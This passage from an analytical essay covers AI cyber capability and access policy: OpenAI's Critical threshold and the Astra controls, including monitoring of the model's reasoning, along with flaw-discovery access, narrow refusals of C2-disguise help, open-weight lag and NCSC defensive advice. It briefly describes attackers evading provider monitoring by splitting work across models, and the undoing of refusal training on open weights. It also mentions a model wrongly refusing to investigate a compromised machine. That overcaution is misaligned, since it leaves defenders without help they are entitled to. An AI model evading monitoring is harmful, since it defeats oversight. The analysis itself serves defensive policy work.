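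To show that an access programme works, a developer would have to publish how many legitimate defenders it turned away, how long the admitted defenders waited, how often admitted accounts were misused, and how many weaknesses the admitted defenders fixed. Without the first two figures, a developer could make its programme look safe by admitting almost nobody.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, where "Critical" is a higher rating than "High". A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

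On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and better protected its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also began monitoring the model's written reasoning during all agentic use, including training, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity. Controls inside the company matter because anyone who stole the weights could use the model without following the company's access rules.

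The Critical rating did not keep the models from the public. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating when it launched the model with safeguards in November. Constantin reports that AISI had tested a pre-release version on 10–13 November and later said its results supported the rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. AISI published those results about two weeks after the launch, so outsiders couldn't consider them when OpenAI made its decision.

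The Zero Energy range results mainly concern the second way of reaching the threshold. They are strong evidence that both models can devise a new attack on a fairly secure network, but weaker evidence that they can carry one out from start to finish, because the models skipped the initial break-in. Still, OpenAI was right not to wait for proof, since a developer that waited until a model had beaten many real critical systems would add its controls too late.

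The threshold measures only what a model could do for an attacker. OpenAI can use it to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, but not to determine which defenders should get the model or whether they could fix the flaws it finds.

### Flaw discovery

Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws much better than any model available to attackers, and somebody asks it to search the PDF reader's code for flaws. On the map, this is the same task for attackers and defenders until a flaw is confirmed. An intruder and the PDF reader's makers could send identical requests, so a filter that refused the intruder would also refuse the makers.

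The developer therefore has to rely mostly on identity and monitoring. It could ask users to show that they maintain the code, or that its owner has hired them to test it. This would exclude independent researchers, who find many flaws in software they have no connection with. The developer could admit them separately, based on flaws they have reported responsibly in the past.

Identity checks can't establish what somebody will do with a model's answers. An employee may misuse their access, and an attacker may steal or buy a verified account. Martin reports NCSC's warning that attackers already buy model access from illegal resellers, and a verified account would be worth more to them than an ordinary one. So the developer should keep monitoring users after admitting them. If the PDF reader's makers ask for a patch and a test of it, that fits their stated purpose. If the same account starts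 looking for machines that run the old version, somebody should investigate.

An attacker could find a flaw with the restricted model and then build the exploit with an open one. The restricted model's developer would see only the search for the flaw, which looks harmless, so monitoring could miss the attack. This is a reason to limit who can search for flaws more strictly than the requests alone would justify.

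Managed access would be a reasonable decision for this row, starting with makers of widely used software who can repair flaws quickly. For volunteers with a long queue of reports, the developer, or a security firm it pays, could instead send checked findings with proposed patches, so that they benefit from the model without having to run it. If open models already find the same flaws equally well, though, the developer should promote access, because a restriction would then slow defenders more than attackers.

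### Hiding a C2 channel

The map classes hiding an intruder's communication channel and finding it as opposed tasks. A model that refuses to make an intruder's traffic look like ordinary office traffic can still give a hospital's security team the help it needs to examine its logs, compare machines and decide which connections to block.

The refusal has to be narrow, because blocking every request that mentions command-and-control would stop an analyst from asking how known malware communicates. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal to investigate a compromised machine in *SecRespond* was a mistake of this kind. A better rule would let the model explain known command-and-control channels and help detect them, but not build or improve ways to disguise them.

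Authorised testers are the exception, because they may need to hide to find out whether the security team would notice a real intruder. Companies that make detectors also need realistic hidden traffic to test them on. The developer can give both groups managed access if they show that the network's owner has agreed, and can limit which systems they may attack. There are far fewer of these people than defenders who need to read logs, so checking them individually takes much less work.

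This refusal barely hinders defenders, but it may not achieve much. Intruders who used ARTEX installed existing remote-access programs and didn't need a new disguise. GPT-6 Astra did hardly any better than its predecessor in Irregular's evasion tests. The refusal would matter more if models got good at evasion, so the developer should repeat those tests with each new model.

### How long a restriction lasts

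Restrictions on a hosted model become less useful once attackers can download an equally good one. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

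AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on The Last Ones. It then looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

| Open model | Test | Closest comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
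| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside the headline figure of "4 to 7 months", so that figure describes only the best open model. The gap was also larger on the long attack than on the narrow tasks. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of cyber skill or lost track of a long plan. But it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them.

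All the closed models in this comparison came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jumps as quickly. If the gap did hold, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

Attackers don't pay more to use open models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap attempt is of little use if it gets stuck, but somebody attacking thousands of organisations may accept a much lower success rate. Safeguards barely hindered AISI when it tested the open models. Developers can train a model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training, and nobody can recall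 the copies.

So restriction delays attackers, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In the earlier example, which used invented delays, a flaw takes 210 days to review, patch and install everywhere. A seven-month lead would just cover that, but a four-month lead would leave customers exposed for about three months, even if defenders found the flaw on the first day. Defenders would get a longer lead if the developer gave them access well before the public release, as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

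The lag also suggests a limit on what to refuse. By June 2026, attackers could download a model about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, so refusing a defender help that Opus 4.6 could have given achieves much less than it would have in February. Refusing may still stop people who use whatever is most convenient, and Anthropic's 832 banned accounts suggest there are many of them. But a developer should base the limits of its safeguards on what the latest open models can't do, and move them as those models improve.

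### Which side gains

The case for restricting a model is stronger if cheap AI helps attackers more than defenders. Li and Zhu argue that agentic AI doesn't inherently favour either side. It makes planning and adaptation cheaper and reduces the need for rare expertise, and both sides can buy it. If an attacker and a defender can get the same answer from the same model, the outcome depends on how quickly each can use it.

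Attackers arguably have the advantage because they may need to succeed only once. Defenders also have to follow regulations and stay within a budget, constraints that attackers can mostly ignore. Every new system an organisation connects gives attackers' agents more routes to try.

Defenders may have an advantage because they can find and fix flaws first, and some are already doing this at scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology providers are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. AISI, in its joint work with NCSC, also thinks that organisations can keep an advantage if they prepare now.

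That last piece of evidence calls for caution. The report appeared on 3 November, and three weeks later NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true, because the attackers were using known weaknesses rather than the new flaws AI was finding. But the patch counts don't show how many customers have installed the patches, and Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, cited the counts while warning that incidents might soon rise to an unprecedented level.

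Li and Zhu take two of these positions. They say that agentic AI favours neither side, but later describe "a persistent advantage for offense" and say that AI in many cases amplifies it. The first two claims are compatible, because a technology can favour neither side even when one side already has an advantage.

If AI amplifies the attackers' lead, it favours attackers in practice, whatever it does "inherently". The amplification claim also doesn't follow from the fact that an attacker needs only one success. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If AI lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts while defenders use it to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is still about 63%. The attacker gains only if the number of attempts grows by a larger factor than the chance of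 success falls.

This seems to be what Li and Zhu expect, and it is plausible for organisations that are slow to repair their systems. A group that used agents to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days had clearly found a way to make more attempts. A browser company that fixes hundreds of flaws in one release may reduce the chance of success just as quickly. The two statements are therefore compatible if the first is about the technology and the second is about most defenders as they are now. The first would then give a developer little help in deciding on access, because the developer has to release its model to existing defenders.

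Li and Zhu respond by counting resilience as a win for defenders. Resilience is a sensible goal for a hospital, but counting it as a win doesn't show that attackers have lost their advantage.

### NCSC's advice for December 2026

Most organisations will never join a restricted-access programme, so they must plan without one. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December with the Zero Energy results, argues that progress in leading models changes every organisation's risk calculation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises its advice: a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and open models will probably reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

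The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if somebody responds in time. It doesn't claim that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The advice has three priorities, and the most urgent is to reduce what the organisation exposes to the internet. For each system that must stay online, the organisation should know it exists, maintain it fast enough, and be able to detect suspicious activity on it, isolate it and recover it. NCSC wants these systems patched within hours, not days. The second priority is old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. The organisation should replace them or take them offline, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside. The third priority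 is the rest of the network, where NCSC recommends passkeys (or multi-factor authentication where passkeys aren't possible), tested backups, incident response practice and removing unsupported software.

The campaign that compromised more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 is evidence that attackers with AI go after exposed devices, which supports putting internet-facing systems first. Zero Energy alone doesn't support that priority, because the models started with access to internal systems. But if a model can take over a network once it gets in, keeping it out becomes more important.

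Patching within hours will be hard for organisations that now take months, and a rushed update can bring down a service. This makes the advice to expose fewer systems to the internet more useful. A hospital may have to schedule downtime before it updates a scanner, but it can take the scanner off the internet today. It then has fewer systems to patch within hours. Those left would include the server that staff use to log in from home.

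KBY Technologies notes that none of this is new, as NCSC itself acknowledges. Nearly all of it also works without AI, so a hospital can start before anyone decides which defenders should get the best models. Its first job is to list every system that is reachable from the public internet and put someone in charge of each.
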